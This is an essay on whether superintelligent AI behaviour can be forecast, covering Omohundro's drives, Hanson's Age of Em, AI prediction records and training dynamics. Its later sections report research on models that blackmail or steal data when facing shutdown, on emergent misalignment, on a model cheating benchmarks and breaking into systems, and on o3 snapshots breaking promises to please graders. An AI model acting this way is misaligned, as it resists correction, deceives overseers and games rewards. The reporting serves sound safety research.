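Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's argument as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and split it into a weak and a strong claim. The weak claim, which they considered nearly certain, is that AIs of a generic design could develop the drives. Each step towards the drives makes the AI better at achieving its goal, so the drives are consistent with whatever goal it started with. The strong claim, that such AIs would very likely develop the drives, needs further assumptions.

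Armstrong and colleagues checked the strong claim against human behaviour. If an AI can have any motivation that a human can, and the drives are nearly universal, most humans should have them too. But many people turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who accepts the strong claim therefore has to assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a large share of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this plausible but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

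The strong claim also assumes that an agent would gain more than it lost by becoming a strict maximiser of expected utility. In the tea, coffee and cocoa example, an inconsistent agent could lose money for ever, but in practice people are fairly good at noticing when someone repeatedly cheats them. An agent that does not yet fully understand its own values might also think it dangerous to reduce them to one formula, because anything the formula left out could be lost for good. The pressure to become a maximiser would be strongest where competitors were looking for weaknesses to exploit.

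Even if an AI maximises expected utility, we learn very little from that alone, because any sequence of decisions fits some utility function. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that to predict the dangerous behaviour, we must also assume that realistic AIs are similar enough for general claims about them to hold, perhaps because their goals are much simpler than human morality. The drives would also have to be strong enough for an AI to sacrifice anything else to them. The theory of rational choice cannot settle whether these assumptions hold, because they are about the AIs that people will actually build.

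Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought Omohundro's model was a useful simplification, as supply and demand curves are for economists even though no buyer or seller behaves exactly as the curves imply. Designers could start from the model, explain how and why a particular AI would depart from it, and judge whether that AI was likely to be safer than one that fit the model.

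## What can expert knowledge forecast without such a derivation?

Economists did not derive supply and demand curves from the laws of physics, yet they can usually use them to predict which way a price will move after a bad harvest. In July 1998, Hanson argued on the Extropians list that people could forecast parts of a world with superintelligence in much the same way. The list discussed Vinge's ideas two months later.

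His main opponent, a subscriber called Dan Clemmensen, held that the motives and actions of a superintelligence are "intrinsically unpredictable", and that nobody could give a probability to any action that physics allows. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could ask an expert about black holes and then check the result from first principles. He said there was no expert on the psychology of superintelligences, and he did not trust the experts on human motivation.

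Hanson objected that people know a vast amount and can express only the tiniest fraction of it as equations derived from first principles. The best experts in banking, he wrote, already know things that bear on banking after the singularity, and people who understand art know things that bear on its art. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Most reliable forecasting does not derive its results from basic laws.
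2. So the lack of a first-principles model of superintelligence does not show that nobody can forecast it.
3. Some existing expert knowledge holds for agents unlike us.
4. So people can already forecast some things about superintelligence.

The second step requires much less than the first. If even one field makes reliable forecasts without deriving them from basic laws, the lack of a derivation does not prove that forecasting is impossible. But this only removes an objection, and the rest of the argument depends on the third step. Knowing about banking helps only if something like banking still exists. Leitl doubted that it would. He thought a biologist who studied food webs would be a better person to ask, but considered even the biologist's forecasts totally unreliable. Clemmensen guessed that a single superintelligence would have no use for banking, and saw no reason why its art should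 resemble ours.

### Weather forecasts without the equations

Weather forecasting is a hard test of the first premise, because meteorologists already have an excellent first-principles model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which divides the atmosphere into cells and uses physical equations to calculate how the air in each one will change. In 2025 the centre also began issuing forecasts from AIFS, a neural network that does not solve those equations. AIFS learned from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and it forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next.

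Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of IFS for forecasts of up to about two weeks. Its rain forecasts gained between half a day and a day, so its forecast for six days ahead was about as good as the IFS forecast for five or five and a half. It also placed tropical cyclones more accurately, though it made them too weak. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report that AIFS runs ten times faster. ECMWF still uses the physics-based IFS, which its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls indispensable for fine detail because IFS has a resolution of 9 kilometres and AIFS 31.

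Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three models that had learned only from past weather underestimated how often records were broken, and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues argued in *Beyond the record* (2026) that this was partly because each model forecast a single value and had learned to minimise its squared error. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 38°C or 42°C, with equal probability, and the record is 41°C. A model that outputs the average will forecast 40°C and miss the record half the time, even if it has the probabilities exactly right.

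Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore compared four learned systems that produce many possible outcomes instead of one with the IFS version that does the same. They used the weather over land in 2022, and counted as a record anything beyond the extremes for that place and month since 1979. The learned systems did better on record heat and cold at almost every distance from two to ten days ahead. As the margin over the old record grew, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reached the same conclusion about heat, but did not rule out that such models have a limited ability to go beyond their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found, in older single-value forecasts, that the ranking of models could reverse depending on which dataset was treated as the truth.

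These results are good evidence for the first premise, although the networks still relied partly on physics. Most of their training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The data covered about 14,600 days, from 1979 to 2018, and the air obeyed the same laws on all of them. Even a record July temperature is only a new value of a familiar quantity. By contrast, nobody has any data on superintelligences.

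Clemmensen admitted that the requirement for first principles might be too strong, but he thought it dangerous to weaken it, because people's vast knowledge and insight had also led them to agree on Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology. He was right that a forecaster can feel as sure of a bad theory as of a good one. But testing, like derivation, can protect people from bad theories. ECMWF can compare each forecast with the weather that follows, so it would know within weeks if AIFS were no good.

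But nobody can test a theory on superintelligences before they exist, so a forecaster has to take a theory that has passed tests elsewhere and ask whether the reasons it works would still apply to them.

### The Age of Em

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson conceded that social and economic theories are less accurate and harder to test than physical ones, but pointed out that economists often make insightful forecasts about situations without precedent. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) attempts such a forecast at length. An em, short for brain emulation, is a program that reproduces the signal processing of a particular person's brain. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that making ems would take cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of every type of brain cell, and that he expected all three to exist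 within roughly a century.

He assumed that ems would arrive, without claiming that they definitely would, and asked field by field what widely accepted theories imply about that scenario. If nobody knows which technology will arrive first, people can describe many scenarios and apply the theories to each. He thought a scenario deserved its own book if it had at least a 1% chance of happening.

His forecast of low wages rests on competition between copies. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour in hardware and power, and its work earns $5. Anyone who can start another copy gains $4 an hour by doing so, and people will keep starting copies while it is profitable. As more ems compete for the same jobs, pay falls, and the copying stops when pay gets close to $1. The same reasoning applies to any worker whom somebody can copy cheaply. Human workers take about twenty years to produce, which is one reason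 their pay can stay well above the cost of their food.

Hanson also forecast that how fast minds run would affect how they meet. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer take at least 50 milliseconds to travel between two places 5,000 kilometres apart. A person barely notices this delay. To an em thinking a thousand times faster than a person, it would feel like 50 seconds, so fast ems who wanted an ordinary conversation would have to run on computers near each other. This forecast would hold for any agent that thinks that fast, whatever it was thinking about.

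In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson asked critics to accept the scenario for the sake of argument and not to judge him much on whether it was likely. He asked them to assess how well each forecast agrees with what simple, widely accepted academic theories imply, and to average this over all of his hundreds of forecasts, since anyone could find a few mistakes. He also asked them to imagine giving the same task to tenured professors of social science, and to say how he would rank among them for accuracy and for the number of forecasts.

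The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016). He put Hanson at the 99th percentile or above for the number of forecasts, but at the 20th for accuracy. Caplan thought that everything depended on which people were emulated, and that no standard theory could settle this. He expected people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson answered that he could not see how most of the details depended on how robot-like the emulations were. He listed some that did not seem to, including low wages, the effects of traffic on the size of cities, and the ease of training one worker and copying it many times.

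The wage forecast mostly supports Hanson. An owner who keeps ems as slaves has the same reason to keep copying them until the last one earns barely more than it costs to run. But free ems could refuse copying that would make them poor, so wages might stay higher if the people scanned were likely to refuse. Caplan's objection is stronger against forecasts about ems' family life or politics, which depend heavily on what the ems are like.

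A good theory gives the wrong answer if a forecaster applies only half of it. Economists explain the size of cities by weighing the benefits of being near other people against costs such as traffic. According to a reader of Hanson's post, an economist who reviewed his book on Amazon complained that Hanson predicted huge cities without showing what ems would gain from living close together.

A forecast can also fully meet Hanson's standard and still be false, because it only has to follow from accepted theories, and those theories may fail for ems. The standard is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it relies on the disputed premise that existing knowledge holds for agents unlike us.

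The book also extends that premise less far than a forecast about superintelligence does. Unlike humans, ems can be copied, sped up or switched off, but Hanson told Horgan that they would have mostly the same range of desires as humans. Psychologists could therefore say a lot about an em, but much less about a superintelligence not copied from a person.

### Forecasting many competing agents

The argument about wages depends very little on what ems are like. It requires several sellers who cannot agree to limit the supply, a cost that none of them can avoid, and a wish for more income. Bostrom's forecast that economic rationality would make competing superintelligences partly predictable relies on similar conditions, but he suspected that there might be only one superintelligence.

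Competition can make a market predictable even if nobody in it is clever. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the rules stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. In the 1970s economists including John Kagel and Raymond Battalio gave rats a limited number of lever presses to use on root beer or Tom Collins mix. When a press delivered less of one drink and more of the other than before, the rats shifted towards the drink whose amount had increased. Rats, people and random programs make choices in very different ways, so these regularities must come at least partly from having a limited budget. A superintelligence would also have a limited budget, though a much larger one.

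None of those traders could change the rules, though. The rats could not break open the dispenser, and the programs could not seize each other's goods. Economists usually assume that people must give something in exchange for what they want. A superintelligence much stronger than its neighbours might take what it wanted, and price theory would then be little help in forecasting its behaviour. So the forecast applies only if the agents are roughly equal in power or some authority can enforce the rules.

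Competing agents may also try to outguess one another. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that, in some strategic situations, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other's behaviour by watching each other's actions. If superintelligences can't always do this, people probably can't always do so either, but the result covers only some situations and only forecasters who rely solely on observed actions. A penalty-taker's next shot may be impossible to predict, but you can still be fairly sure that the player won't always shoot to the left, because goalkeepers would notice.

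Leitl thought that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast range of predictability between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He had pointed out in an earlier post that a theory does not have to fit exactly, because a forecaster can add random error to it. The error spreads the probabilities more widely but still leaves some outcomes more likely than others.

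Hanson proposed to predict even the motives of future agents by combining the motives they would inherit from their ancestors with the effects of selection, which favours motives that lead agents to survive and multiply. For example, suppose one self-copying probe belongs to a kind that doubles in number every ten years, and another to a kind that doubles every twenty. If nothing limits their growth, after 200 years there will be about a million of the first kind and a thousand of the second. A forecaster who knew nothing about their makers' reasons could still predict that about 99.9% of the probes would be fast copiers.

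Clemmensen objected that selection acts on populations, whereas he thought only the first superintelligence would matter to us. He also objected that a superintelligence would control its own motives, so it might not keep the ones it inherited. Hanson answered that human cultures have long had a lot of control over their motives, since they choose what to teach the young, yet selection has still had a big effect on which cultures exist today. He was also puzzled by the idea of a single vast entity in which no part ever copied itself or changed.

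Hanson's answer about cultures is good, but it depends on there having been many cultures. If one superintelligence prevents any rival from arising, selection has no alternatives to act on, and the superintelligence's motives could be almost anything. Selection might still act among its colonies if their goals drifted apart. Like Caplan's question about who becomes an em, the question of how many superintelligences there will be has to be answered before economics can be applied, and no standard theory answers it.

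### Which theories would carry over?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a long-standing pattern can break when people try to use it. After the Second World War, years of higher inflation in several countries tended to be years of lower unemployment, partly because inflation took people by surprise. A firm that saw its prices rising thought customers wanted more of its goods, and hired more workers. It looked as though a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, but once people expected inflation, they allowed for it in their wages and prices, and the extra jobs did not appear. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%.

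The Lucas critique is that a pattern in people's behaviour may depend on circumstances that a new policy changes. Lucas wanted economists to start from what a policy would not change, mainly people's preferences and the technology available to them, and then work out how people would respond. Superintelligence would change the technology, and some of the agents would have different preferences, so Lucas's remedy would not be enough.

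An agent can also respond to the forecast itself. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises this problem for an AI that tries to predict the people around it, who may adapt once they expect it to predict them. A superintelligence could likewise read published forecasts of its behaviour and defy them if it gained something by surprising people. A published forecast is safest from this problem when the agent has no reason to prove it wrong, or no way to, as with the forecast that it will not send signals faster than light.

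Hanson's own example, banking, illustrates this. Lenders charge interest partly because they could be using the money for something else, and borrowers pay it because they would rather have the money now than later. The same reasons would apply to two superintelligences if one had spare computers this year and the other needed them. Credit scores, by contrast, come from formulas that statisticians fit to the past behaviour of human borrowers, so they would not help predict whether a superintelligence would repay. Bankers ask for collateral because they cannot see whether a borrower intends to repay, but two programs that could inspect each other's code might not need it. A banking expert therefore has some relevant knowledge, but can identify it only by knowing why each practice exists.

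Theories about human psychology also carry over, because people, if they survive, will still be people, at least for a while. Armstrong and colleagues drew from Kurzweil's fiction the forecast that people will attribute feelings to machines that are not much like humans. They thought this forecast quite solid, because people have already attributed feelings to trees, clouds and storms, and have become convinced that very simple chat programs were conscious. They were much less sure that social relationships between people and AIs could hold a mixed society together, since that also depends on how the AIs would respond.

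A critic in Clemmensen's position could point out that the theories most likely to still hold are the ones closest to first principles. The arithmetic of selection is nearly a theorem, and so is the effect of a budget. Theories that draw on richer knowledge of how people behave predict more, but they are the most likely to fail. This is a strong objection to forecasting a post-human society in the detail of *The Age of Em*. It does not defeat the third premise, because knowing that a theory applies to a case is itself expert knowledge. For example, nobody could have calculated from physics that rats would switch to the drink that took less work to get.

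### The record of forecasts about AI

Some expert knowledge is trained judgement rather than theory. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that people should trust it only if the expert works in an environment regular enough to contain patterns and has had long practice with prompt feedback to learn them. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. People who forecast the behaviour of superintelligences get no feedback, so their hunches deserve little trust, however distinguished they are. According to a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Armstrong and colleagues also reproduce, experts do well on repetitive problems about things and badly on unique problems about behaviour.

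The record of forecasts about AI gives some idea of how much this matters. Armstrong and colleagues sorted the forecasts into dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field, such as Omohundro's argument about drives. *The Age of Em* is a scenario. They also distinguished six ways of arriving at a forecast:

- causal models, which calculate a result from its causes, as IFS does
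- non-causal models, which extend a pattern without explaining it, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years
- the outside view, which puts the case in a group of similar ones and expects it to go the same way
- philosophical arguments
- the judgement of experts
- the judgement of non-experts.

Many forecasts combine several of these, often with an expert's judgement filling the gaps. Someone may use Moore's law to estimate when computers will reach a certain speed, but that gives a date for human-level AI only if they are right that this speed is enough.

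*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions showed no sign of converging, and more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014.

That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet recorded how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each had predictions in both groups.

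Armstrong then compared the groups again, using better categories. Among researchers who worked specifically on human-level general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse. The differences between groups do not show that any group was accurate, and people who expect success soon may be more likely to enter the field. Sotala (2016), in a note also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still thought experts were poor at making these predictions. His reasons were that they disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and they had little chance to learn from feedback.

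Credentials were a poor guide to accuracy in two famous forecasts about artificial intelligence. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, included several of the people who knew most about computers. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no training in the field, predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, partly because human language is ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was largely right, and for the right reasons, but that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group. Dreyfus then went too far and concluded that digital computers were close to their limit.

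Kurzweil's predictions allow a more exact test. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke this description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting predictions that had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments, and rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false. They could not classify 11%. One volunteer made 172 of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the figures by only about one percentage point.

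Assessors rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were specific, for example that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers. It is hard to judge how impressive it was, because nobody asked other forecasters to describe 2009 in the same detail. Kurzweil scored himself at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.

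Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model, roughly that computing power would keep growing exponentially, deserved more trust than his judgement. The model held up well, but he gave himself high marks, which suggested that he was not learning much from his mistakes. Computer chess gives similar evidence. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), their answers tended to be too pessimistic, while people who extended the trend of the previous two decades came very close to the correct year, 1997.

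Models have their own weakness, since the trends they extrapolate may stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggested testing a model by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone differently. Moore's law does well on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change to the past fifty years that would have prevented computers from improving rapidly. Kurzweil's broader law, which puts biological evolution and technology on one accelerating curve, does badly, because a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks could perhaps have started a small industrial revolution.

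A model also works better for progress that comes from steady effort than for progress that needs a new idea. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs a new idea, and asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved.

Imagining a different history is also a useful test for forecasts about superintelligence, where there is no trend to extend. Competition between owners of cheaply copied workers should push pay down towards the cost of running those workers in almost any history where such workers and owners exist. The forecast that there will be many competing superintelligences fails the test, because small differences, such as one laboratory being a year ahead of the others, could make it true or false.

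## Does it help to know how the agent was made?

Every superintelligence will have a history, and knowing a creature's history can help people predict its behaviour, even if the creature is very strange. Bostrom gave the example of an intelligent alien. It would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury and its young, or if it resented free-riders, provided its species was social. A machine need not care about any of these things, so to forecast what it will care about, people need to know how that particular machine was made.

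Besides convergent instrumental goals, Bostrom's 2012 paper offered two ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. A forecaster can start from what its designers wanted or, if they copied a human mind to make it, from what that person wanted.

### Designers and templates

If designers can give a superintelligence a particular goal that it keeps, they can expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Bostrom called this predictability through design competence. Forecasters can use it before the agent exists by asking who will build the agent and what they will want it to do. For example, if a health agency succeeds in building an agent to eradicate malaria, malaria will probably disappear, even if nobody can guess how.

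The forecast fails if the designers build in the wrong goal or if the goal changes later. For example, Bostrom thought an agent might delete part of its goal if the expected benefit of keeping that part didn't justify the resources needed to store it.

Predictability through inheritance applies to an agent copied from a human template, such as one of Hanson's ems. The copy might have the person's motives, and might keep some of them after being enhanced to superintelligence. Bostrom urged caution because copying the person, running the program or enhancing it could corrupt those motives. Brain disease shows that this could happen. In the early stages of one form of frontotemporal dementia, people often become indifferent to their own families while their memory still works fairly well. If scanning damaged the same circuits, the copy could know everything the person knew but care about different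 things.

Makers who copy a person can reproduce that person's values without understanding them, just as you can photocopy a page in a language you can't read. Designers who start from nothing have to work out what they want and how to express it.

### The track hypothesis

In the 1998 symposium, Bostrom suggested that knowing the values of superintelligences' creators might be enough to predict the world after the singularity. He reasoned that superintelligences would be created by people, or would be enhanced people, and would have the technology to reshape the world to suit their values. He thought the plausible candidates were the values that many of the most influential people would probably hold when the first superintelligence appeared.

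Each of these values defines what Bostrom called an attractor, the state of the world with the most of whatever that value counts as good. If the value is pleasure, the superintelligence would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because the future would have a small number of tracks, and once on one of them it would continue to the end.

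If the hypothesis is right, the distant future could be easier to forecast than the years just after superintelligence. Similarly, nobody can predict the route of a raindrop that falls in the Swiss Alps, but if rivers carry it to the sea, it will end up in the North Sea, the Mediterranean, the Adriatic or the Black Sea.

The hypothesis assumes that nobody makes a serious mistake. Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values. He did not expect it to rebel against values that its makers had successfully given it, since a tendency to rebel is at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it is hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

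If mistakes are common, a superintelligence could have a goal that nobody chose to give it. That goal may not be on the forecaster's list of plausible values, and the forecaster learns little from studying the makers about which of the other goals is most likely.

The list may also be hard to write. A large company's engineers, executives and investors disagree with one another, and most people have many values and would not want to sacrifice the rest for any one of them. The agent they build might pursue a compromise that nobody held beforehand.

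Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which value would win might not know much about the future, because it might be hard to calculate which physical structure would maximise that value. If the value were pleasure, a forecaster would have to know whether a few enormous minds would feel more of it than trillions of small ones. The forecaster could still rule out some futures, such as a galaxy full of park benches.

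### Goals that nobody writes down

AI companies publish long documents, called specifications or constitutions, on how their models should behave, so it has turned out to be fairly easy to find out what the makers want. It is harder to know whether the companies succeed, because they train their systems instead of programming goals into them.

The makers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, train it in stages and do not write a goal into the network at any of them. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its makers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In a further stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores.

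An agent can learn the wrong goal without any obvious blunder by its designers, as with the robot that learned to look for red squares instead of solving mazes. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and the researchers discovered this only when they moved the coin. Bostrom's premise is therefore more demanding than the words "serious mistake" suggest, because designers must avoid errors that do not show up in the agent's behaviour during training.

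Knowing more about the training can still improve a forecast. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. The first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in fields such as art and fashion. The difference could not have been predicted from the cheese examples alone, but someone who had also read the documents might have predicted it.

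Li's team then used the method to teach models the reasons for their intended values. They tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can respond with blackmail, espionage or data theft. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in an older model. An existing method from OpenAI reduced the rates to 14% and 48%. This is some evidence that designers can get the behaviour they intend in situations they did not train for. But Li's team studied only one kind of misbehaviour and did not test whether the improvement would persist after reinforcement learning.

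### Misbehaviour that researchers did not expect

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave seriously harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, and its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

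The effect surprised the team that found it, and the experts they surveyed before publishing failed to anticipate it. The eight questions showed the effect clearly, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. But a forecaster who knew exactly how the team had trained the model would still have missed a large change in its behaviour.

A plausible explanation, offered afterwards, is that a model trained on human writing has learned what sorts of people write what sorts of things. Someone who hands over dangerous code without a warning is probably malicious, so training on such code may push the model towards imitating a malicious person in general. Later experiments fit this explanation. When some of the same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, it began to express 19th-century opinions, for example that a woman's proper place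 is in the home. Human writing seems to act as a looser template than the copy of one particular brain that Bostrom had in mind.

The explanation also fits one of Betley's control experiments, in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. A helpful person might write the same code in that situation, and the model trained on those examples did not turn hostile.

Even with this explanation, it is hard to predict when misbehaviour will spread. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic led by Richard Qi trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which they named "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks and broke into computer systems when it was trying to score well. But on tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to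 help plan a terrorist attack unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

A forecaster who relied on emergent misalignment would probably have expected Hacker Opus to become malicious in general. Alexander suggested that the model may treat cheating as a way to get through training, so it has no need to reinterpret itself as a villain. This explanation is possible, but nobody used it to predict the result beforehand.

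### Forecasting what training will strengthen

Researchers have done better at forecasting how often a model will do something after training if it already did it sometimes before. Their method comes from population genetics. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives becomes more common, much as a gene spreads when its carriers have more offspring.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this to a training method that has the model try each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage A, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how often the model does it, by κη × π × A. The constant κη depends on the training set-up,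 and the Beam team estimated it from a single run.

Suppose the model writes a short plan in 40% of its attempts, with an average advantage of 0.1, and double-checks its arithmetic in 1%, with an average advantage of 1. Planning gains 0.04 × κη and checking gains 0.01 × κη, so planning spreads faster at first, though checking speeds up as it becomes more common. The Beam team found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency could change dramatically. Combining the starting frequency with the advantage gave more accurate forecasts.

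*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a related forecast, in which researchers change what the grader rewards. The grader is a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. To find how much a feature such as formatting adds to the score, the researchers delete it from a set of answers, leave every other character in place, and measure how far the score drops. They then edit the reward model, repeat the measurement, and use the changes to predict how the answers of the model being trained will shift over the next few hundred steps. This resembles what Lucas wanted economists to do, because the forecast starts from incentives rather than past behaviour.

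The forecast has to account for features that occur together. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, with an average score of 0.6, and half are short, with an average score of 0.4. The covariance between length and score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. With a step size of 1, the proportion of long answers rises by about that much, from 50% to 55%. This happens even if length has no effect on the grader's scores and long answers score higher only because they are better formatted.

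*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Some actions had a trait that was correlated with quality, but the reward depended only on quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The researchers then used the same equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, to track traits in small language models during training. Tracking is easier than forecasting, however, because researchers can keep measuring the covariance between trait and reward as training proceeds. To forecast the end of a long run from its beginning, they have to know how that covariance will change.

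These methods also assume that the model already shows the behaviour. If it appears in none of the attempts, π is zero and so is the predicted gain. The Beam report's formula for reward has a similar limit, because the predicted reward levels off at roughly the score the model could get by making several attempts and keeping the best. That makes sense for a fairly short stage of training that mostly selects among existing abilities, but a superintelligence would do many things that no earlier model had done.

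### Pleasing the grader

Training could strengthen a general motive as well as particular habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a motive as a pattern in the network that favours actions the model predicts will lead to some result. A reward-seeking motive favours actions the model predicts will score highly. In 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra described models that pursue whatever produces their reward rather than the task their makers intended.

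*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very unlikely, but the less likely it is initially, the more varied the training must be.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose that each training environment has a trick that works only there, with a starting weight of 0.1, while reward-seeking works everywhere but starts with a weight of 0.0001. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick's weight is still 1,000 times larger. But if each of the 20 rounds takes place in a different environment, each trick's weight doubles only once, to 0.2, while the weight of reward-seeking doubles 20 times, to about 105.

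Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) quantifies such arguments. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues from Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training set-ups and models. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

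Testing whether a model is seeking reward is difficult, because a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. A model that follows users should change its style to match what it has read about users, and a reward-seeker should match the grader.

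Using opposite preferences was important because in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the party they were trying to please would agree. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

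They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents had said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% if they had said that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In another experiment, training a smaller OpenAI model to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

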